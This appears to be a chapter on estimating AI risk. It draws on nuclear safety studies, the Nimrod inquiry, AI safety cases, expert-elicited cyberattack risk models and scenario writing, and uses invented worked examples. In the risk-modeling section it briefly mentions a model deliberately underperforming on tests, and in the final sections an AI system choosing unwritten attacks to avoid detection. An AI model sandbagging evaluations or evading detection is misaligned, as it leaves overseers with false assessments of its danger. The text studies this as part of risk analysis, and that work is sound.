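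Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. Human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once and nobody tested people on the variations, so the figure doesn't show that people are more consistent either. The choice of 16 answers is somewhat arbitrary, since any model that makes mistakes will look worse as the required number rises. A hospital should choose a number that matches its use. A chatbot that drafts letters for a doctor to check may need to be right only most of the time, but one that adjusts a patient's dose every day for a year has to be right 365 times in a row.

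### What incident databases can support

A large collection of cases ought to reveal more of the faults that averages hide than a single case can. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of harm involving AI. Contributors submit the reports, and volunteer editors check them and group those about the same event. By January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues.

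An event enters the database only if somebody notices the harm, realises that AI was involved and tells a journalist, and a contributor then submits the story. Many harms go unnoticed or are never linked to AI. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program read the application. The database is also likely to be missing harms that companies settle privately and those that reporters find too dull or complicated to cover.

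AI developers don't fill these gaps. Rao and colleagues looked at 461,181 model cards (the pages where developers describe their models) on the website Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section about risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance. Most still had the website's template text.

The team also compared the database with a collection of risks that researchers had identified. Researchers emphasised poor governance, effects on society and threats to people's control over their own lives, but these accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share involved malicious use and misinformation, which both researchers and developers had paid less attention to. Rao and colleagues think this is because human behaviour is hard to predict.

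That may be true, but the database's sources could produce the same pattern. A fraud with a faked voice has a victim, a date and a sum of money, so it makes a good news story. If millions of people slowly came to rely too much on chatbots, there would be no particular event for a reporter to write about. The comparison is a good reason for researchers to think harder about fraud, but it is weak evidence that the other risks matter less.

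Press attention can also make the number of recorded incidents rise when the harm hasn't. Suppose AI causes 1,000 injuries every year, and newspapers cover 2% of them in the first year and 6% in the second. A database built from news reports would add 20 incidents in the first year and 60 in the second. A famous lawsuit could easily have this effect, because reporters start looking for similar cases and families recognise what might have happened to them. Growth in the use of AI would also add incidents, even if each use had become safer.

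Changing the reporting rules has a similar effect. American regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars, so those records should be much more complete than a collection of news stories. But until 2025, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes with the automation switched on. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police.

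Even the cleaned-up count isn't a crash rate, because companies must report crashes but not miles. The count includes 89 crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another taxi company. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside Zoox can tell whether it is the safest or the most dangerous of the three. After the collision in San Francisco, Cruise's settlement with NHTSA required it to report its miles in every postal code, but that requirement applied only to Cruise.

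If two databases collect incidents independently, statisticians can use their overlap to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose one database holds 300 incidents, the other holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The first contains 60 of the second's 200, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, its 300 are 30% of the total, so the total is about 1,000. But databases that draw on the same newspapers aren't independent. They tend to share the famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

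For most AI harms, an incident database gives at best a rough minimum for the number of events, and only if news reports identify the cause correctly. It is much more useful for learning what can go wrong. A team can search it for failures of systems like its own, check whether the same fault has appeared at several companies, and turn the cases into new tests. The team doesn't need a denominator for this, and one well-documented incident can be more useful than fifty brief reports.

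## How safety cases use scenarios and numbers

Incident records are little help in assessing a reactor or an AI model that nobody has used yet. Its builders have to show in advance that it will be safe enough. In several industries they do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases contain both scenarios and numbers. The nuclear industry was trying to combine them decades before AI developers did, and its early attempts went badly.

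### From credible accidents to probabilities

America's first nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), judged reactors by *design-basis accidents*, a fixed list of scenarios that a plant had to survive. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, explains that designers had to plan for any event the AEC considered credible, such as losing the outside electricity supply. Engineers used their judgment to decide which events were credible, and designers could ignore the rest, even possible ones such as a meteor strike.

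A fixed list gives designers something definite to work on, but it treats every accident as either certain enough to plan for or not worth considering. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes how the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer came to find this arbitrary. In 1967 Farmer proposed looking at a range of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence, and setting stricter limits on the largest.

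The AEC already had estimates of the consequences of a reactor accident, but no reliable probabilities. A 1957 study for the agency estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that nobody knew, and some experts refused to give a number. It updated the study in 1965 but didn't publish the update. The consequences looked even worse because reactors had grown. One new estimate, based on the short operating record, was that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The first seems to have been an upper limit, like those from the rule of three, and the second was too optimistic to believe.

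In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again with a staff of nearly 60. They produced the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, in 1975. Kaplan and Garrick later answered the study's critics.

### A small event tree

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Suppose a reactor loses the water supply that carries away its heat. In 1969 the consultant E. P. Epler estimated that faults of this general kind happened about once a year at each plant, and that emergency shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand attempts. The other two probabilities are invented: after a failed shutdown, emergency cooling fails one time in ten, and if it does, the containment building leaks one time in ten.

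| Shutdown | Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Times per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Plant stops safely | 0.999 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | No meltdown | 0.0009 |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | Meltdown inside the building | 0.00009 |
| Fails | Fails | Leaks | Radioactive release | 0.00001 |

Each row is a scenario, and multiplying the numbers along its branches gives its frequency. One reactor would release radiation in this way once in 100,000 years, and a thousand reactors would together do so about once a century. The tree also helps engineers choose between improvements. Halving the rate of failed shutdowns would halve the frequency of all three bad outcomes, while a stronger containment building would prevent releases but not meltdowns.

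The probabilities at the branches can come from fault trees like the one for a car that won't start, except that the causes are broken valves, failed pumps and human mistakes. WASH-1400's main innovation was combining event trees with fault trees.

Multiplying failure probabilities can badly understate the risk when failures share a cause. If two shutdown systems each fail independently once in a thousand attempts, both will fail together once in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from something that disables both systems, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, both will fail about once in 20,000. General Electric put the chance of a fault combined with a failed shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense". A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In March 1975, a single fire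 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

The results of the draft study surprised even Rasmussen's team. The team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly sixty times the one in a million that regulators usually assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, and much less from the huge pipe breaks that dominated the design-basis list. The team also found that most accidents would do less damage than people feared.

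But the AEC wanted to reassure the public, and its chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. We can calculate poker odds exactly, but the odds of a meltdown were far less certain. In 1978 a review committee praised the study's methods but found that it had understated its uncertainties and that its summary claimed too much. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

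### What people learned from Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps failed, a relief valve stuck open, and the control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for hours. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

Many people concluded from the Three Mile Island accident that safety work should not rely on design-basis accidents. That work had concentrated on large, sudden losses of coolant, but a plant that could survive those had melted down because of a small one. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks as a major danger, so its reputation recovered quickly.

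The study was right about the type of accident but had not predicted the accident itself. Bartel points out that it examined a different reactor design and listed no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they misread an instrument.

The accident didn't confirm WASH-1400's probability either. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. Even over 500 reactor-years, a rate of one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years gives only about a 3% chance of a meltdown, so the accident was some evidence that the true rate was higher. But one event is weak evidence, and a 1990 study with many more years of data concluded that plants were safer than WASH-1400 had estimated. WASH-1400's ranking of the dangers was useful even to people who distrusted its total risk estimate. Since 1995, American regulators' policy has been to use probabilities alongside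 the older requirements.

### The parts of a safety case

British regulators require safety cases for new systems in fields such as defence, nuclear power and rail. A safety case has four main parts. The *claim* is what its writers want to establish, such as "this train is safe enough to carry passengers at 200 kilometres an hour". The *evidence* includes test results, calculations and operating records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. The *assumptions* are what the writers take for granted, such as regular maintenance of the brakes.

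Scenarios usually appear in safety cases as hazards that the writers must rule out or make rare enough. Numbers usually serve as evidence about one step in one of those scenarios. For example, a company's main claim could be that the invented health chatbot now causes no more than 12 serious injuries a year, down from 182 a year (3.5 a week) before its repairs.

| Hazard | Injuries a year, at most | Evidence | Assumption |
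|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong dose | 3 | No wrong answers to 10,000 test questions | People act on wrong doses as often as before |
| Tells someone with stroke symptoms to wait | 6 | A new emergency warning appeared in all 50 tests | Patients describe symptoms as the testers did |
| Misses a dangerous combination of drugs | 3 | A new automatic check covers 90% of such combinations | Patients list all their drugs |

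The first two limits come from the rule of three. A warning that passes fifty tests without a failure could still fail up to 6% of the time, and 6% of the original 104 stroke injuries a year is about 6. The automatic check would leave 10% of the original 26 injuries from drug combinations, or about 3. The argument is that the three limits add up to 12.

Laying out the case like this makes its weaknesses easier to find. A doctor might know that stroke patients often can't describe their symptoms clearly, which would undermine the second row however many tests the company ran. The table also shows that 50 more stroke tests would reduce the total limit more than another 10,000 questions about doses would.

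But the case also assumes that the chatbot has no other important way to hurt people, and that assumption doesn't appear in any row. If every test question concerned adults, and parents have begun asking about doses for small children, the main claim could be false even if all the evidence in the table is accurate.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case hadn't prevented the accident.

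*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, includes an extract that describes the Nimrod safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it looked because the aircraft was getting older and flying more demanding missions, and the fleet had a history of fuel leaks that nobody had treated as a warning.

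Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the manufacturer wrote the safety case without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. The case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The writers had apparently listed the fatal hazard but declared the aircraft safe without ruling it out, so a longer list would not have helped much. Haddon-Cave also complains that military safety cases generally gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Even rough probabilities might have corrected this.

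He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving operators a major part in writing them. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

### Whether safety cases encourage bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless writing. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that they invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show. Engineers whose task is to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and they can always find some. She concludes that regulators shouldn't certify systems based on an argument for safety.

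She prefers to search for scenarios in which a system does something dangerous, including ones in which no part breaks. A trial of her method on an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component worked as its designers intended. This result supports searching for dangerous scenarios, but the account comes from the method's inventor, and no second team assessed the same system with a safety case for comparison.

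Leveson also overstates what the Nimrod investigation found. She writes that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, budget cuts and an ageing fleet.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety-case system for Britain's offshore oil industry, replied to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias matters but argues that a strong regulator can counter it by challenging the case. He adds that detailed safety rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also cites a 2003 review which found that safety cases had improved how companies identified hazards, and that some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically.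 But the review covered *perceived* benefits, and companies that have paid for a safety case may be inclined to think it useful.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, offered a different reply on an engineers' mailing list. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) cites a study in which confirmation bias played no part in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. This doesn't answer Leveson's main worry, because a safety case can be logical and still leave out the evidence that would have refuted it.

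Experiments could settle some of this, but there are very few. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation writers use affects the structure of their arguments, a much narrower question than whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work on them. Companies keep their cases confidential, and few would pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers could compare the results. Habli and colleagues add that safety cases are best compared with other ways of spending the same money on safety, few of which have good evidence behind them either.

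Researchers could still run a small experiment. They could plant known faults in a simulated medical device, ask some teams to argue that the device is safe and others to find out how it could kill someone, and count the faults each team finds.

### Putting a number on confidence

In 2024 several groups proposed safety cases for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model can't cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for the first kind, applied to cyberattacks. A developer would base test tasks on attack scenarios and use the model's poor scores as evidence that it couldn't carry out the attacks. Arguments like this were easier to make for 2024 models than for later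 ones.

A regulator who reads a safety case has to decide how much to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in the main claim as a probability that depends on confidence in every supporting claim, argument and piece of evidence. The paper tries this on an argument about cyberattacks and finds defensible numbers hard to produce, though trying to produce them can expose weak points in the case.

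The probability that a safety claim is true differs from any failure rate in the claim. In "We are 90% confident that the chatbot causes at most 12 serious injuries a year", 90% is the probability that the claim is true, and 12 serious injuries a year is the limit on the failure rate. Low confidence may only mean that the argument for the claim is bad, not that the system is dangerous.

Confidence in a safety case can fall quickly as the case grows. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three rows of the chatbot's case. The probability that all three are right could be as high as 95%, if they are either all right or all wrong, or as low as 85%, if at most one of them can be wrong. If the assessor is also only 70% confident that no important hazard is missing, the probability that the whole argument holds is between 55% and 70%. More testing of the three rows could not raise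 it above 70%.

Doubts about a test can limit confidence in much the same way. Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the chatbot meets its target for doses, and the software that marks the test answers has a 10% chance of being faulty and passing everything. An endless run of clean results would raise the assessor's confidence to at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%, because faulty software would also pass a chatbot that misses the target. Having a pharmacist check a hundred answers by hand could be more useful than running another million automatic tests.

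These calculations are only as reliable as the judgments that go into them. A review by NASA (2016) found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in safety arguments gives trustworthy results, and showed that some methods can give implausible ones. A single estimate of 90% confidence is also hard to check against events, because measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A developer could at least start to build a record of forecasts by writing dozens of safety cases, each with a stated confidence and a claim that later incidents could refute.

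### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case that works by ruling out a list of hazards needs a complete list to show that the system is safe. Developers can make every listed hazard extremely unlikely without learning anything about Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the hazards not on the list. They will probably underestimate that category, as people did when a car's fault tree omitted the battery.

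*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that probabilistic assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail. That is reasonable for a reactor with known parts, but much less so for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways its developers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

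Any list of hazards can be made complete by making it vague enough. Robert Budnitz, who served on the committee that reviewed WASH-1400, said about 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences. His claim is defensible if "a small leak damages the core" counts as a sequence, but not if the list had to include operators turning off the pumps. Similarly, "the AI harms someone" covers every harm to people, but no test could rule it out. Developers need hazards specific enough to test, but the more specific the hazards are, the more the list will leave out.

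Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic search, developed by Wisakanto and colleagues. A team goes through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, considers how each could lead to harm, and then works backward from possible harms to their causes. This should find hazards that the team would miss if it began with familiar scenarios, though it can't show that none are left.

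Another approach is to add protections that don't depend on knowing how the accident starts. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material even though the accident followed a path that WASH-1400 hadn't listed. In the 1960s General Electric had wanted to relax containment requirements in return for more reliable emergency cooling, which it said would make a meltdown practically impossible. For the chatbot, a similar protection might be a pharmacist who must approve any unusual prescription, whether the mistake came from a wrong dose, a child's weight or something nobody has thought of. But the pharmacist can't help a patient who follows bad advice about tablets already at home, so this protection needs its own list of harms it won't prevent.

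Developers can also roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by asking two teams to list hazards separately. If one team finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the method for estimating missing incidents from two databases gives an estimate of about 50 hazards, four more than the teams found between them. As with databases that share sources, the estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, so a team of chatbot engineers and a team of nurses would produce a better estimate than two teams of engineers.

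## Risk models that attach probabilities to scenarios

A safety case is an argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. To estimate the size of that risk, analysts can build a *risk model*. They break scenarios into steps, attach a probability or quantity to each step, and calculate the total risk from these values. The event trees for nuclear reactors were an early example. Risk models for AI are newer and harder to build, partly because the harm often depends on what criminals decide to do.

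Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They think AI companies focus too much on what their models can do. A dangerous capability is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who wants to use it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing representative scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine a type of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable governments), a type of target and a method of attack. Their example gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favor attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with most.

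They then break each scenario into quantities to estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The chance of success usually needs splitting further. If an attacker must complete several steps, the probabilities of completing each step are multiplied together. If either of two independent routes is enough, the attacker fails only when both fail, so an attacker with a 10% chance of tricking an employee and a 5% chance of exploiting a software flaw has a 14.5% chance of getting in.

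The third step is to estimate every quantity for attackers who use little or no AI. The team relies on base rates and reports of past attacks, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test this review, the team sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is reassuring about one reviewer, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

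Next, the team picks measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. They use benchmarks because these are cheap to run on every new model. Red-team exercises and experiments with human participants are expensive, and their results are soon out of date. One of the team's benchmarks, Cybench, is a set of hacking puzzles that they can rank by difficulty.

Specialists then estimate the *uplift*, which is how much the use of an AI system increases the number of attackers, their success or their reach. The team might ask them to suppose that a certain puzzle is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and then to estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could write a particular kind of malware. The specialists do this for about five puzzles of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve that links benchmark results to probabilities. When a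 company releases a new model, the team can read an estimate off the curve without consulting the specialists again.

This is a form of *expert elicitation*, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. The experts follow a version of the Delphi method in which they discuss their first answers before revising them. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. One risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

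The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting damage and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible totals instead of one number.

### An invented fraud

Suppose criminals call small companies, pretend to be a supplier, and ask the bookkeeper to pay a bill into a new account. The figures below are invented.

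| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Total loss per year | $10 million | $60 million |

AI increases the losses sixfold, mainly because the number of attempts triples. An AI company that tested only how persuasive its model was would find the higher success rate and expect losses of $16 million.

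The $60 million is only a best guess. Suppose the experts are 90% sure, for each of the four quantities with AI, that the true value lies between half and double their estimate. Multiplying the four lowest values gives less than $4 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $960 million, but all four estimates are unlikely to be so wrong in the same direction. If a simulation draws the four values independently, 90% of its results will fall between about $15 million and $240 million. (This assumes lognormal distributions, in which half and double are equally far from the best guess.)

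The average result is about $86 million. It exceeds the best guess of $60 million because losses can rise much further above that amount than they can fall below it. About 27% of the results exceed $100 million. Murray and colleagues want regulators to have this kind of figure, the probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Barrett and colleagues applied the method in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine risk models and used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to divide the attacks into steps. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of the results, AI raised the estimated risk across types of attack. In some scenarios it mainly gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or made attacks possible for less skilled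 people.

These differences affect which defenses are worthwhile. Stopping a model from writing malware won't help much against criminals who already have malware and use AI to contact ten times as many victims.

The results are estimates from experts, some of them simulated by language models, so they don't show that AI has increased cybercrime by any particular amount. But at least one of the estimates could be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues expect moderately skilled groups to carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, once AI can solve nearly all the tasks in another benchmark, BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

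### Errors that move together

The range for the fraud losses assumed that the errors in the experts' four estimates were independent. If all four estimates are instead wrong by the same factor, the 90% range runs from under $4 million to $960 million, and the average rises from $86 million to about $248 million. Assuming independence can therefore make the range too narrow and the expected harm much too low.

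The errors are probably connected. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. More criminals may also attempt an attack if it succeeds more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this.

Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence between steps. Experts estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The simulation also takes all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert who thinks AI helps criminals with every step will produce consistently high totals. But this can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that relies on the benchmark will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh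 every other number in their risk models if they included it.

Analysts could estimate the connection between every pair of quantities, but five quantities have ten pairs and ten quantities have 45. Data on the strength of these connections is rarely available, so the extra estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove.

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which factors directly influence which others, reduces the work because analysts can ignore pairs with no arrow between them. Murray and colleagues use a simple network to combine their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier paper by Jackson, Raman and others, proposes using one to decide when a risk is high enough for a regulator to order an audit or a pause. This network covers the wider causes of risk, including the strength of the defenses, rather than following one attack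 from start to finish.

For the telephone fraud, a very small network might make the chance of losing more than $100 million depend on two things.

| AI can imitate a supplier convincingly | Banks delay unusual payments | Chance of losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 2% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is convincing enough, an independent 30% chance that banks delay payments, and an overall 28% chance of such losses. If a test shows that AI is convincing enough, the chance of losses rises to 48%. A regulator who had promised to act at 40% would then have to act, and could lower the chance to 20% by making all banks delay unusual payments.

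The table doubles in length with every yes-or-no influence that analysts add, so ten influences require 1,024 probabilities. Because the arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, the network also can't show banks responding to fraud, criminals changing their methods and the banks responding again.

### Long chains and small numbers

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump won the next year.

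Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast to illustrate the *multiple-stage fallacy*, his term for making an event seem very unlikely by dividing it into many stages. He thought people did this because they forget that success at the early stages is evidence about the later ones, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same result. One nomination can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so 50% was a strange estimate for the fifth.

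The estimated probability of a scenario can depend heavily on how an analyst breaks it down. Suppose an expert thinks a gang has a 40% chance of breaking into a company's network. An analyst divides the break-in into four steps, and the expert gives each a reasonable-sounding 70%. Multiplied together, these give only 24%; the expert would have had to give each step about 80% to get 40%. If the analyst then adds two more independent routes, each with a 24% chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to 56%.

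Forecasts of AI catastrophe can be sensitive to modest changes in their inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Adding ten percentage points to each, capped at 99%, gives about 12.5%. Few people could defend 65% over 75% for a question like this, yet raising all six probabilities this way more than doubles the estimate. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

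Murray and colleagues recognise part of this problem. When experts estimate specific paths, they may miss others they would have allowed for in an overall judgment. They may also picture different versions of each step, so the combined result describes no attack that could really happen. The team therefore leaves out steps an attacker doesn't strictly need, and avoids splitting a step when good data already exist on how often it succeeds.

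These rules should help, but a detailed model can err high as well as low. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to lower an estimate, while listing alternative routes tends to raise it, as it did when experts considered the break-up of Canada. A sensible check would be to ask experts for the overall probability as well as the probability of each part, and have them explain any large difference.

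### What the scenarios leave out

If each of Barrett and colleagues' nine models covers one combination of attacker, target and method, together they cover less than 2% of the 560 combinations in Murray and colleagues' example. They may cover a much larger share of the harm, because some combinations rarely occur, but nobody knows how large that share is. Murray and colleagues say they had to give up breadth to make the scenarios detailed enough to estimate.

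Risk models of this kind can include an extra term for routes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete but set this term to zero for simplicity, which gives Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category no probability. Their choice of scenarios also favors familiar attacks. They justify this by noting that the models look only 12 months ahead, but a year is a long time when AI is improving quickly. They also warn that their method probably underestimates total damage if a few enormous attacks cause most of it.

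Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants raised the concern that many current estimates are lower limits. A lower limit can show that a risk deserves attention and may help people compare defenses, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) trade some detail for wider coverage. Assessors search for hazards using a taxonomy of a system's features and the parts of society it could affect, an approach that could also help people write safety cases. They imagine each capability at full strength while everything else stays the same, and consider what could go wrong both because the system is good at something and because it is bad at it.

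One example is an AI system that makes slightly biased diagnoses. The harm accumulates over many patients, and hospitals that buy similar systems all put the same group at a disadvantage. Nobody intends this harm, so analysts who start by counting attackers would miss it.

Assessors then assign each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an event that has never happened would be falsely precise. Bands that each span a factor of ten also lose much less information than a scale of low, medium and high.

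However, bands are hard to combine into a total. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% to 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is between about 10% and 65%. Wisakanto and colleagues think a single total hides too much anyway, and also group their results by type of risk.

When assessors disagree, they examine each other's reasons and then choose the highest reasonable estimate. This protects against underestimating a risk, but the results aren't best guesses. Comparing them with Murray and colleagues' estimates could make one risk look larger than another when only the assessors' caution differed. Covering the whole taxonomy could also produce more scenarios than a team has time to assess.

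### Dark speculation

People still have to imagine specific catastrophes, even when a taxonomy suggests where to look. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that institutions do this regularly. It divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has imagined. In each round of the proposed process, one group writes a detailed account of a new catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers then add the result to a running total and commission another scenario.

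The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of catastrophes, and each Z is the cost of one of them. Both are uncertain. If the number of catastrophes is independent of their costs, the average annual loss is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by their average cost. A catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and costs $5 billion therefore adds $100 million to the average annual loss.

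An analyst who looks only at past events misses this amount until the catastrophe happens. Carpenter and colleagues assume that even analysts who don't speculate systematically will allow for part of it. If those analysts allow for a quarter of it, their estimate is $75 million too low.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a biased choice of scenarios is better than not speculating. But new scenarios improve the total only if the underwriters' estimates for them are reasonably good. If the underwriters price the same catastrophe at $300 million a year, their error is $200 million, much larger than the error of the analyst who allowed for only a quarter of the risk.

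The proposal builds on an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance program. The government described a fictional attack to insurers, in which a car bomb made with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. It specified the wind direction and the neighborhoods downwind. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the claims from injured workers. They could do this because the details let them look up which of their customers were in the affected area.

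However, insurers were asked to estimate the scenario's losses, not its probability, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal. The details that help with estimating losses also make the probability harder to judge. The chance of an attack at exactly that corner and time is practically zero, so underwriters would have to decide what wider class of attacks the scenario represents. "Radioactive car bombs in American cities" and "terrorist attacks with unusual weapons" could have very different frequencies, and two scenarios might represent overlapping classes.

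Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be skeptical. A writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable may be a poor judge of how likely it is. Independent underwriters can assign a very low frequency to a horrifying scenario, so the process might calm some fears as well as reveal neglected risks.

Their mathematical argument for this assumes that the underwriters make smaller errors about larger catastrophes. They don't test that assumption, and the Canadian exercise gives some reason to doubt it, since working through detailed scenarios inflated even specialists' probabilities. Reading a scenario someone else wrote could affect the underwriters' estimates too. A second group could estimate the probability of the same catastrophe from a one-sentence summary, to show how much the story had affected the first group's estimate.

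The scenarios could be useful even if their probabilities are poorly estimated. If a scenario includes a moment when somebody could have prevented the disaster, it suggests a safeguard. But criminals could also learn from published scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that an AI system trying to avoid detection could choose a kind of attack that nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although outsiders then couldn't check them.

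### From test scores to estimates of harm

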